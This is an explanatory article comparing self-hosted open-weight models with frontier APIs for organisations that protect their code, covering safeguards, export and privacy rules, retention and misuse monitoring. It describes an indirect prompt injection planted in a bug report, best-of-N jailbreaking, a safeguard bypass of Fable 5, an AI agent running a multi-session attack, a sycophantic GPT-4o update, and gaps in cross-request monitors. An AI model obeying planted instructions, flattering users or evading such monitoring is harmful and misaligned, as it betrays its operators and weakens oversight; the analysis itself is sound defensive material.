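# Running open-weight models privately or using frontier APIs: the safety trade-offs for organisations that cannot send code out

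## What changes when an organisation runs the model itself?

A large language model is a program whose answers depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. Developers distribute these models in two main ways. Some keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text over a network and receive the model's answer. A frontier API gives paid access to one of the most capable closed models, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Other developers publish the weights as files, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. These models are usually called open-weight, and examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

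Most of these models are less open than the label "open source", which people often give them, implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who release weights usually keep back the training code and data, and that some, such as Meta, attach restrictive licence conditions. Without the data, an organisation can still run the model but cannot check what it learned from.

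Inference means running a trained model. In private inference, the organisation uses hardware it controls, so no prompts or code reach an outside party. The organisation is then the operator, which means it runs the model and is responsible for its use. With a frontier API, a provider runs the model and the organisation is a customer.

Using an open-weight model does not by itself keep code private. Z.ai and other companies serve open-weight models through their own APIs, and a developer who uses one sends code to an outside party, just as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic does. The model may also behave differently through an API. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud-based servers, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's API or a third party's might give different results,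 especially on security and safeguards. Installing the model on a rented server, as CAISI did, removes the model provider but still puts the code on the cloud company's hardware while the model processes it. Confidential computing is meant to address this by using hardware designed to keep a machine's owner from reading what it processes.

### One request, followed through both set-ups

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and files and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test". The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (including one that runs shell commands), a description of the agent's permissions, the current directory and, last, the developer's sentence. The agent has not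 yet opened any source file. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command to run the test suite. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The output contains an error message and a file name, so the model calls a tool to read that file, and the harness sends everything again with the file included. After more rounds, the model issues tool calls to edit the code and rerun the tests, then writes a final message to the developer.

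The model receives only what the agent opens or prints. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single task, so even a small repair can send much of a codebase to wherever the model runs. Codex also does not rely on the server to store the conversation, so each request repeats the conversation so far, unless the harness has condensed it.

All of this works the same way in both set-ups. Bolin notes that the address to which Codex sends its requests is a setting, and a news item, InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), adds that the harness does not depend on any particular model. Once a server is running, moving from a frontier API to private inference can take only a few lines in a configuration file. The difference is who runs the server at that address.

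Running the model privately changes who can read the code. With a frontier API, every file the agent opens goes to the provider. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the provider's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. With private inference, the text crosses an internal network, where only the organisation's administrators and anyone who has broken in could read it. This holds only if the harness doesn't send data out either. According to *Data usage*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent's web tool sends a page's host name to Anthropic to check against a blocklist before fetching the page. It does this whichever company serves the model, unless someone switches the check off. The check doesn't send source code, but the name of an internal server can reveal a project. An organisation that uses a ready-made harness with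 its own model has to find such connections and close them.

**Who can block the request.** A request to repair an ordinary test is unlikely to be blocked, but one for a security tool might be if the test checks that an attack still works against an old version of some program. With a frontier API, the model may refuse, the provider's separate classifier may stop the prompt or the answer, and the provider may restrict the account if such requests accumulate. With private inference, the model may still refuse, but the only other safeguards are those the operator has installed. In both cases, the harness can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command.

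An organisation that runs the model itself decides what its server logs. If it logs nothing, it may be unable to reconstruct what somebody with a stolen login asked for. Anthropic, by contrast, stores commercial Claude Code customers' data for 30 days as standard. Some customers can get zero data retention, a commitment not to store prompts or responses after processing, although Anthropic's *Zero data retention* page mentions models that require retention by default. Whatever the server logs, a copy may remain on the developer's machine, where Claude Code keeps transcripts in plain text for 30 days by default.

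**Who can change the model.** A provider can repair, replace or withdraw its model for every customer at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. A provider can also change the model's instructions without changing its weights, because the provider's server writes the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt.

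The developer of a downloaded model can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one or make anyone install the new one. Within the terms of the licence, the operator can fine-tune the model (train it further, for instance on its own code) or quantise it (store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). Either step may weaken the model's caution. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally erode a model's safety training. But the operator also decides when the model changes, so its test results remain valid until it makes a change. API customers receive fixes without asking for them but cannot count on the same stability.

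### Which protections come with the download

Developers of closed models use several layers of protection so that if one fails, others remain, an approach called defence-in-depth. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Four layers matter to an organisation choosing between running a model itself and using an API.

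| Layer | What it consists of | With a frontier API | With private inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level safeguards | Refusals and other cautious behaviour trained into the weights | Present; the provider controls the weights | Present as far as the developer trained them in; whoever holds the weights can remove them |
| System-level safeguards | Filters and classifiers that check prompts and outputs | The provider runs them | Absent until the operator adds them |
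| Account enforcement by the provider | Identity checks, usage limits, suspension for misuse | The provider does this | Absent; the operator can use its own logins and staff rules |
| The organisation's own controls | Limits on files, commands and network access; code review | The organisation's job | The organisation's job |

An organisation that downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards built into the model itself. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI therefore left the providers' classifiers on for the closed models and added nothing to the open-weight ones, because that is how they would run if an organisation simply hosted them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, is called a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other parties will build the systems around the models. OpenAI adds that, in some contexts,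 enterprises will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its API.

An organisation that serves an open-weight model to its own staff can put back some of the safeguards that a provider would supply. Staff don't need to hold the weights. They can reach the model through an internal address, much as they would reach a provider's, and the operator can put a login, a filter and a log there. This is easier than the task the UK government's AI Security Institute has in mind, in which a developer wants to restrain anyone who might download the model. For that developer, the Institute judges that system-level, access and maintenance safeguards are "largely infeasible" once the weights are public, and that model-level ones become much more difficult.

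Casper and colleagues object that external filters are trivial to disable for users with access to the model. Inside an organisation, this applies to server administrators and to an intruder who has obtained their rights, but not to a developer who can only send prompts. An outsider who only wants an unfiltered copy can download one instead of breaking in. So the objection seems to bear more on how few people should be able to switch off system-level safeguards than on whether an operator can have them.

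The filter is usually a guard model, a separate and often smaller model that classifies prompts, outputs or actions as allowed or not. Operators can download these too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight one and leaves developers to decide whether and how to use its verdicts. Tse and colleagues say guard models prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors, and regard them as a starting point for an operator's own safety system. This is reasonable, because a guard model only produces a verdict. Somebody in the organisation still has to write the policy it applies and decide what happens to a colleague whose requests it keeps flagging.

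### Four meanings of "safe"

People who ask whether a model is safe to use on company code may mean any of four kinds of safety. Running the model privately instead of using a frontier API improves some of them and worsens others.

The clearest benefit of running the model in-house is that no copy of the code goes to an outside provider, and for some organisations this is enough to decide the matter. Suppose a bank has found a flaw in its payment system but not yet fixed it. An agent that works on this code through a frontier API puts a copy of the flawed function on the provider's servers, where a breach could expose it. Private inference avoids creating that copy.

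An organisation that runs a model privately loses the provider's safeguards against misuse by staff or intruders. For example, an intruder with a developer's stolen login might ask the model to write a program that encrypts the company's file servers for ransom. With a frontier API, the model may refuse, the provider's classifier may catch the request, and the provider may suspend the account. With private inference, the model may still refuse, but the operator has to build any other safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts use without oversight among the risks of open-weight models. An organisation with secret code does not want outside oversight, so it has to provide its own.

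A third concern is that outsiders might turn the agent against its owner. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a stranger might file a bug report against a library that the company maintains and hide in it an instruction for any AI agent to send the contents of the credentials file to a certain address. The developer who asks the agent to deal with the report has done nothing wrong, so checks on the developer's identity or intentions are of little use. The outcome depends on whether the model follows the planted instruction and whether the harness lets it act. Private inference does not remove this danger. An agent that runs on the organisation's own hardware but can reach the internet can still send the code out, even though no provider sees a prompt. Restrictions in the harness help, but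 only where they apply. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex; tools from elsewhere need their own guardrails.

Safety in the last sense can fail without an attacker. Asked to fix the failing test, the agent may empty a database table because the test expects an empty one, or it may repair the function with a query that lets any customer read another customer's records. The test then passes, and a model's ability to refuse harmful requests doesn't help because the request was harmless. Preventing this kind of damage depends on how good the model is, how much the agent is allowed to change, and whether a colleague reviews the change before it goes live. If the open-weight model is worse at programming than the frontier model, running it privately to keep the code secret may also introduce more faults.

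## Why can some organisations not send their code to a provider?

When an organisation says it cannot send its code out, it may mean that doing so would be a crime, or only that its chief executive dislikes the idea. The reason matters because an organisation that runs its own model gives up the provider's safeguards and perhaps some code quality. If the reason is weak, the organisation may be able to keep both by finding a provider whose terms it can accept.

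### Classified and export-controlled code

The strictest restrictions apply to classified work. US contractors that hold classified information must follow the security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, a federal regulation created by the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The rules cover classified information that contractors develop as well as what they receive, so code written for a classified system can be classified too. Classified code must stay on systems that the government has approved for it, which rules out an ordinary commercial API. The rules don't bar closed models, so a provider could install one inside an approved facility if the government agreed, but a contractor can't arrange that alone.

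Export-controlled code is harder to judge. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data and software. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover most other goods and software, including those with both civilian and military uses. Under either set of rules, letting a foreign person see controlled code can count as an export, even if the code never leaves the building.

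Both sets of rules exempt some encrypted transfers, but encrypting the traffic to an API is not enough by itself to exempt inference. The ITAR exemption is section 120.54, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It covers unclassified technical data protected by end-to-end encryption of at least 128-bit strength, provided that nobody intentionally sends the data to, or stores it in, certain barred countries. "End-to-end" means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the intended recipient's, and that no third party receives the means of decryption. The EAR version, BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, defines the term in nearly the same words.

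Inference doesn't seem to qualify for ITAR's exemption for encrypted data, because the provider needs the means to decrypt each prompt. If the provider is a third party, the exemption doesn't apply. If it is the intended recipient, ITAR requires it to be a US person in the United States or to hold a licence or other approval. Either way, someone has to ask who can read the prompts once they reach the provider.

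*International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), the notice that introduced the exemption, explains why the Department of State refused to make it wider. Several companies had asked for it to cover services that turn data into clear text on the way to the recipient so that an application, such as a virus scanner or a spell-checker, can process it. The Department instead required data to stay encrypted whenever it is outside an authorised boundary. The notice predates coding agents and does not mention AI, so applying it to inference is a matter of interpretation, but a language model, like a spell-checker, needs readable text to work on.

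The same notice closes off two workarounds. The first is tokenisation, which replaces sensitive names in the code with random labels before the code is sent. The Department declined to treat it as equivalent to encryption because no recognised standard sets a minimum strength for it. (This is unrelated to the "tokens" that language models split text into, which hide nothing.) The second is relying on a provider's contractual promise not to store the data in a barred country. The Department refused to make such promises a safe harbour and said it would review possible violations case by case. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters should be very careful of misusing new end-to-end encryption carve-out* (2020), export specialists took a similar view of keys, saying that a commercial service that holds the decryption key is not providing end-to-end encryption, even if it encrypts everything.

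Confidential computing makes this less clear. If the hardware prevents the provider from reading the prompt and only the customer controls the keys, a lawyer might argue that the protected part of the server is inside the customer's own security boundary. Neither the regulation nor the Department's explanation settles the point, so an exporter that wants to rely on this argument would be wise to ask the Department first.

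Under section 120.54 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), sending technical data from a person in the United States to a US person in the United States is not an export, whether or not the data is encrypted. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain a matching provision. A US company can therefore use an outside provider without exporting its code, if the provider runs the model in the United States and lets only US persons read the data. ITAR also requires authorisation before anyone gives a foreign person a password or key that could open the data, even if that person never looks at it. Some cloud companies run separate regions for government work along these lines. A standard commercial API may not meet these conditions, because frontier developers employ foreign nationals.

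Private inference has to meet the same condition. If a foreign engineer can open the logs of the company's own model server and those logs contain controlled code, the company may have made an unlicensed export even though no provider was involved.

### Rules that allow some outside machines

Much government work involves information that is unclassified but still needs protection. The US calls this controlled unclassified information, and it can include software for a military contract. A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, lets a contractor store or process this information in an outside cloud if the cloud meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. According to *No Longer Cloudy*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Defense Department accepts a service as equivalent if it already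 holds a FedRAMP authorisation at Moderate or High level, or if an outside assessor confirms that it complies with every control in the Moderate baseline. Because the clause covers processing as well as storage, it applies even if the provider deletes prompts immediately. A contractor may therefore be able to use a model through one company's cloud but not through another's. If the code is also export-controlled, the contractor must comply with those rules too.

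European financial firms often cite the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which does not ban outside AI services but regulates the contracts for them. Article 30 requires a written contract that lists the countries where the supplier will process and store data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include inspection rights, and Article 28 requires the firm to have a plan for leaving the supplier. These rules may still keep a bank from using a provider if the provider won't accept the terms or if negotiating them would take a year.

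US health-privacy rules work in a similar way. Under 45 CFR 164.502(e), a hospital may pass patient data to a supplier that has agreed in writing to protect it, usually called a business associate agreement. The agreement has to cover the company that receives the data, and that company can change when a new model comes out. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a Reddit user whose organisation used models through Amazon's Bedrock service because it had such an agreement with Amazon. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, prompts sent through Bedrock went on to Anthropic, which at first retained them for 30 days, and the user asked whether Anthropic would sign an agreement too. A German commenter called the new arrangement a deal breaker. Two anonymous comments are little evidence of how common such objections are, but the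 first describes a real legal gap, since an agreement with Amazon alone may not cover Anthropic.

Private contracts can be stricter than any of these laws. A software company may have promised a client that nobody outside a named team will see the client's code. Sending that code to a provider would break the promise, even if the provider stored nothing. Lawyers also have a duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6 calls for reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure, but it does not ban the use of suppliers. In both cases the client can consent, so the first step is to ask the client for permission.

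### Why a coding agent makes these rules harder to keep

Older coding assistants offered autocomplete. They sent the lines around the cursor, perhaps with some from related files, and returned a suggestion. A developer who had to protect one file could switch the tool off before opening that file.

An agent chooses what to read, so it may share data that the developer did not intend to share. If a developer at an insurer asks why a nightly job keeps failing, the agent may search the whole repository for a function name, open a log that contains customers' policy numbers, and print a configuration file that contains the database password. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, lists source code, internal documents and customer details among the things that agents and similar tools send to a model. He runs Ollama, which makes software for running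 open-weight models on one's own machines, so he benefits when companies worry about this, but his description fits how the agent loop works.

If an agent can open all ten thousand files in a repository, the restricted files determine where the model may run, even if the law restricts only five. The organisation can instead move those five somewhere the agent can't reach. Passwords need to be moved too, because anyone who obtains a copy of one can use it until somebody changes it.

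### Trade secrets, rivals and foreign courts

Other organisations have no rule against sending code out but choose not to. Samsung is the best-known case. In spring 2023, soon after its semiconductor division had allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Korean media reported that engineers had pasted confidential source code into it. Samsung then banned generative AI tools on company devices. According to Bloomberg, which saw the internal memo, the company worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data held on outside servers. The engineers chose what to paste, but they were using a consumer service, which at the time could use conversations for training. Business terms have since become stricter, and OpenAI now states that it does not train on business customers' data by default.

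Trade-secret law gives companies a reason to be careful with their code but does not require them to keep it on their own machines. In the US, 18 U.S.C. § 1839 protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement with the provider can be one of those measures, but pasting code into a personal account is harder to defend as reasonable.

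The fear that a provider may become a competitor is harder to settle by contract. Frontier developers sell their own coding tools, and Morgan points out that a company's code is valuable to anyone who wants to train a model. Some customers used to deal with this by buying access through a cloud company that kept prompts away from the developer. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted in InfoQ, argued that this neutrality was the whole value of Bedrock and that the terms for Fable 5 removed it. None of this is evidence that a frontier provider has broken a promise and used a business customer's code, but the worry is that a customer would have trouble finding out if one did.

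A provider can also lose control over how long it keeps data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a district judge refused in June to reconsider the order. OpenAI, a party to the case, says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered most ChatGPT users, as well as API customers on standard terms, whose prompts and answers it normally removes after 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, because the judge excluded that product at a hearing, or API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve.

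OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A later order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, but the sample left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

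So a promise to delete code after 30 days holds only while no court orders otherwise. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, expected that paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect. The order posed the least risk to customers whose data OpenAI had never stored, which supports using zero retention at least as much as private inference. Choosing a European data centre gives limited protection, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a US provider controls wherever it is stored. Farris raised this concern about Fable 5, and it also applies to data that the provider keeps.

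### Access can also disappear

Organisations that depend on a frontier API also risk losing access to the model, whether or not their code is secret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export-control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including Americans. It explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

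Amazon also revoked access on Bedrock, so buying through a cloud company made no difference. The government had acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintains that weaker models, some of them public for months, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

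The practical damage was probably limited. Few companies can have come to depend on models that had been out for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But the case is an important precedent. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The article warns that a company could commit an export violation if an internal tool passed a foreign colleague's requests to a controlled model. It advises companies to find every integration that might do so, especially those that switch to the newest model automatically. A second US provider might not be a complete backup, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

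A model on the organisation's own machines would have kept running through all of this, although a government can still forbid a company from using one. An organisation with staff in several countries may therefore want a tested open-weight model as a backup, even if it is allowed to send its code to a provider.

### How many organisations run open-weight models?

Figures on adoption come mostly from companies that sell something related. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. The open-weight share of the text passing through that gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures cover only Vercel's customers, and because they are shares of traffic, a few heavy users can change them a lot. More importantly, this traffic goes over a network to outside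 hosts, so the rise is evidence that developers like open-weight models but hardly suggests that they run them privately.

Morgan's figures come closer to measuring private use. He writes that about 10 million developers use Ollama each month and that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have it installed on desktops. Both numbers come from his own company, and the second may include firms where only one employee has installed the program. He also cites a Menlo Ventures report that open models' share of business use is rising, but he gives no number, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

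The motive in these accounts is mainly cost. Gillin describes open-weight models as relief from rising bills, and Morgan describes a financial technology company that spent 60% of its yearly budget on a frontier model in three months. Morgan says business leaders also ask him where their data goes and how long a provider keeps it. Neither author counts the organisations that run a model privately because a rule requires it, and they could be a small part of the total.

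### Testing "we cannot"

An organisation can test its own reason by asking what an outside service would have to offer to be acceptable.

| Reason | Does it forbid every outside machine? | What would make one acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Classified work | Every machine the government has not approved | Installation in an approved facility |
| Export-controlled code (US sender) | No | A US location where only US persons can read the data or hold keys, or a licence |
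| US controlled unclassified information | No | FedRAMP Moderate authorisation or its equivalent |
| EU financial rules | No | A contract on location, with inspection and exit terms for important functions |
| US patient data | No | A signed agreement that covers each company receiving the data |
| A client's code | Sometimes, depending on the contract | The client's consent |
| Trade secrets | No | Confidentiality terms and controlled accounts |
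| Fear of court orders | No | A provider that stores nothing |

Only the restriction in the first row and some client contracts come close to a complete ban on sending code out. Most of the others limit who may read the code, where, or under what agreement. Zero retention fully resolves only the concern in the last row. A provider that retains nothing could still have foreign administrators where the rules require US persons, or lack a required authorisation for its cloud service.

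A company that keeps its repositories with an outside hosting service already lets another firm hold its code. It may still have good reasons to refuse an AI provider, such as different contract terms or a fear that the provider will train on its code, but it should name them, because better terms might remove them. The answer can also differ within one organisation. A defence supplier might run an open-weight model for its missile software and use a frontier API for its public website, provided that the agent working on the website has no login to the machines that hold the rest of its code.

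## Can a frontier model be used without the provider keeping the code?

A model can only work on code it receives in readable form, so the machine running the model holds a copy for at least as long as the request takes. Afterwards the provider may delete the copy, store it for a month, or write it to storage the customer controls. There are now several arrangements between an ordinary API account and a model on the organisation's own hardware. They differ in who could read the code and for how long, and in whether the customer relies on a contract, an encryption key or hardware to keep others out. They also differ in how much the provider can still monitor for misuse.

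### Zero data retention

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company offers zero data retention (ZDR), a promise to store nothing after processing a request, only to API customers it considers eligible. OpenAI's staff also cannot review these customers' prompts or responses. The promise is contractual. OpenAI's servers still decrypt every prompt, and a customer cannot tell from outside whether OpenAI has deleted it. The customer can ask for an auditor's report and sue if the promise proves false, but neither would stop an intruder on OpenAI's servers from reading prompts as they pass through.

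ZDR also has gaps. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its systems flag and has people check them. This exception will rarely affect source code. Developers are more likely to be affected by the fact that ZDR doesn't cover every API function. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, a little-known site's summary of OpenAI's documentation, lists uploaded files, batch jobs, stored conversations and vector stores (searchable indexes of documents) among the functions with their own storage rules. If a developer uploads an archive of the repository for an agent to search, the archive may stay on OpenAI's servers even though the account has ZDR. Data that the agent sends to another company's tools falls under that company's policies. An organisation therefore has to check each function that its harness uses.

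Most of the provider's safeguards continue under zero data retention (ZDR). The model still refuses some requests, classifiers check each request in real time, and the provider can suspend an account. But the provider can no longer review a customer's past requests.

### A closed model inside a large cloud

Some cloud companies sell access to other developers' closed models, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. The cloud company runs the model in its own data centres, so its systems, not the model developer's, have access to the code. A business that already keeps its repositories with Amazon can therefore use Claude this way without giving its code to another company.

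This arrangement also relies on a contract, but with a different company. The model's refusals remain because they are trained into its weights. The developer's monitoring does not carry over in full, because the developer cannot look for patterns in prompts it does not receive. The cloud company can run its own checks, but only on its own customers, so an attacker who spreads requests over two clouds would be harder to notice.

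For its most capable models, Anthropic changed these terms in June 2026.

### The retention dispute of 2026

On June 9, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for both models on every platform that offered them. The same rule applies to later models that it designates as "Covered Models" because they are much more capable and therefore more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the latest two designated on November 9. Most business customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their data. The rule affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR), who tend to have the strongest reasons for secrecy. They could keep ZDR for older models, and a company that bought directly from Anthropic could turn on storage in one workspace without changing its others.

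Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that the model will answer one. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Each prompt may look only slightly odd on its own, so a filter that discards each request after checking it would miss the pattern that comparing the requests would reveal.

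Anthropic later also gave a real case, an operation documented in its September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. The case supports the claim that serious attacks span sessions, but it is weaker evidence that the storage has to last 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days. A patient attacker could space the steps further apart than that.

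By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored data. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, with each access recorded in a log they could not alter. Anthropic deleted all other data after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data longer. For customers of Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic's page says that the stored copy stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud, but InfoQ had reported that prompts sent through Bedrock went on to Anthropic. The terms may have changed between the two accounts. Either way, a customer needs to know both where the copy is stored and who may open it.

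Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that, for these companies, letting another firm store their data meant notifying their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits. Some also objected to who would review their data, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The same objection would apply to export-controlled code if a reviewer were a foreign national.

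Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On August 19, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR) available. Both companies were concerned about misuse spread across several conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The companies disagreed about whether the provider had to keep the records to detect such patterns.

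Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. For those customers, it gave up the storage it had called essential a few weeks before. It may have judged that they posed little risk, or feared losing them. EFS opened as a public beta on November 23. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the 30-day requirement remains, but customers can now keep the records in their own cloud accounts. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* had reported in September that customers would apply their own retention policies, so a buyer should check the period in its contract.

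### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose an intruder has stolen a developer's login at a company that uses EFS. On Monday the intruder asks Claude about a flaw in the company's file server, and on Thursday asks how to avoid setting off its security software.

Each request reaches the model as usual, and real-time classifiers check it. The system then writes an encrypted record of the prompt and response to storage the customer rents from its cloud provider, and deletes the temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, adds that the record may include the model's reasoning. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and controls the audit log.

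Anthropic's software later scans the stored records. Jon Turow, responsible for safeguards on Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs this software in occasional 15-minute scans. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen logins, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. The software has to read the text to do this, so the company's keys cannot block it. The keys do protect the records from Anthropic's staff and from anyone who steals the stored files.

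If the scan connects Monday's request with Thursday's, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* says this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or responses. The company's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot open the conversations. The company has to provide the staff who investigate and report back to Anthropic.

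Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged conversations, but Exame reports that the company's staff cannot directly read the stored records because of their protected format. It is unclear how analysts get from an identifier to the conversation, so a company should ask. If its analysts can't, it will need its own transcripts, such as those Claude Code leaves on developers' machines.

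The company also has to switch on the right options, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate choices. If it enables only automated review, the provider may still store its records. According to Exame, the documentation for Anthropic's own platform limits EFS to requests through the Messages API, the main interface for sending prompts to Claude. EFS doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the records.

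When customers buy a model through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security. These customers regain much of the separation from the developer that they lost in June. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system would handle the same intruder similarly. The existing checks examine each request separately. Private Safety Processing then analyses related requests together, using records in customer-controlled storage. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that its systems discard the data after the analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse they detect.

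When the system finds a pattern of suspected misuse, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates with its own records. OpenAI's staff can see the content only if the customer chooses to share it.

This could be a problem for a company with secret code. Suppose its security team asks the model to write tests that attack an old version of the company's own product. OpenAI might see only a severe alert in the cyberattack category. The company could explain that the work was legitimate, but its best evidence might be the code it wanted to keep secret. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details on how it would handle false alarms. Before signing, a company should agree with OpenAI on what evidence it would accept and whether the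 account would stay open during an appeal.

The Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) says the rollout began in September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month. Prospective customers should ask for it, because the August preview does not explain how encrypted records can be analysed without exposing them to staff. Neither that preview nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS gives detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, but these were mostly large buyers who wanted such a product, and their praise does not show whether it catches attackers.

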